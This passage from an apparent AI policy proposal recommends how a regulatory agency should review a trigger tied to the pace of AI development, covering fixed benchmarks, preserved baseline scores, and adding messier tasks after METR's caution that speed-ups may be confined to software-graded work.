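The agency should review the trigger every six months at first, because the estimates have moved quickly. It should also fix the benchmarks and the baseline period in advance and keep the old scores, so that no company can change its measured pace by revising earlier results. The benchmarks are the part most likely to need replacing. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. If the first reviews find that progress on messier work hasn't sped up, the agency should add such tasks to the benchmarks or raise the threshold.
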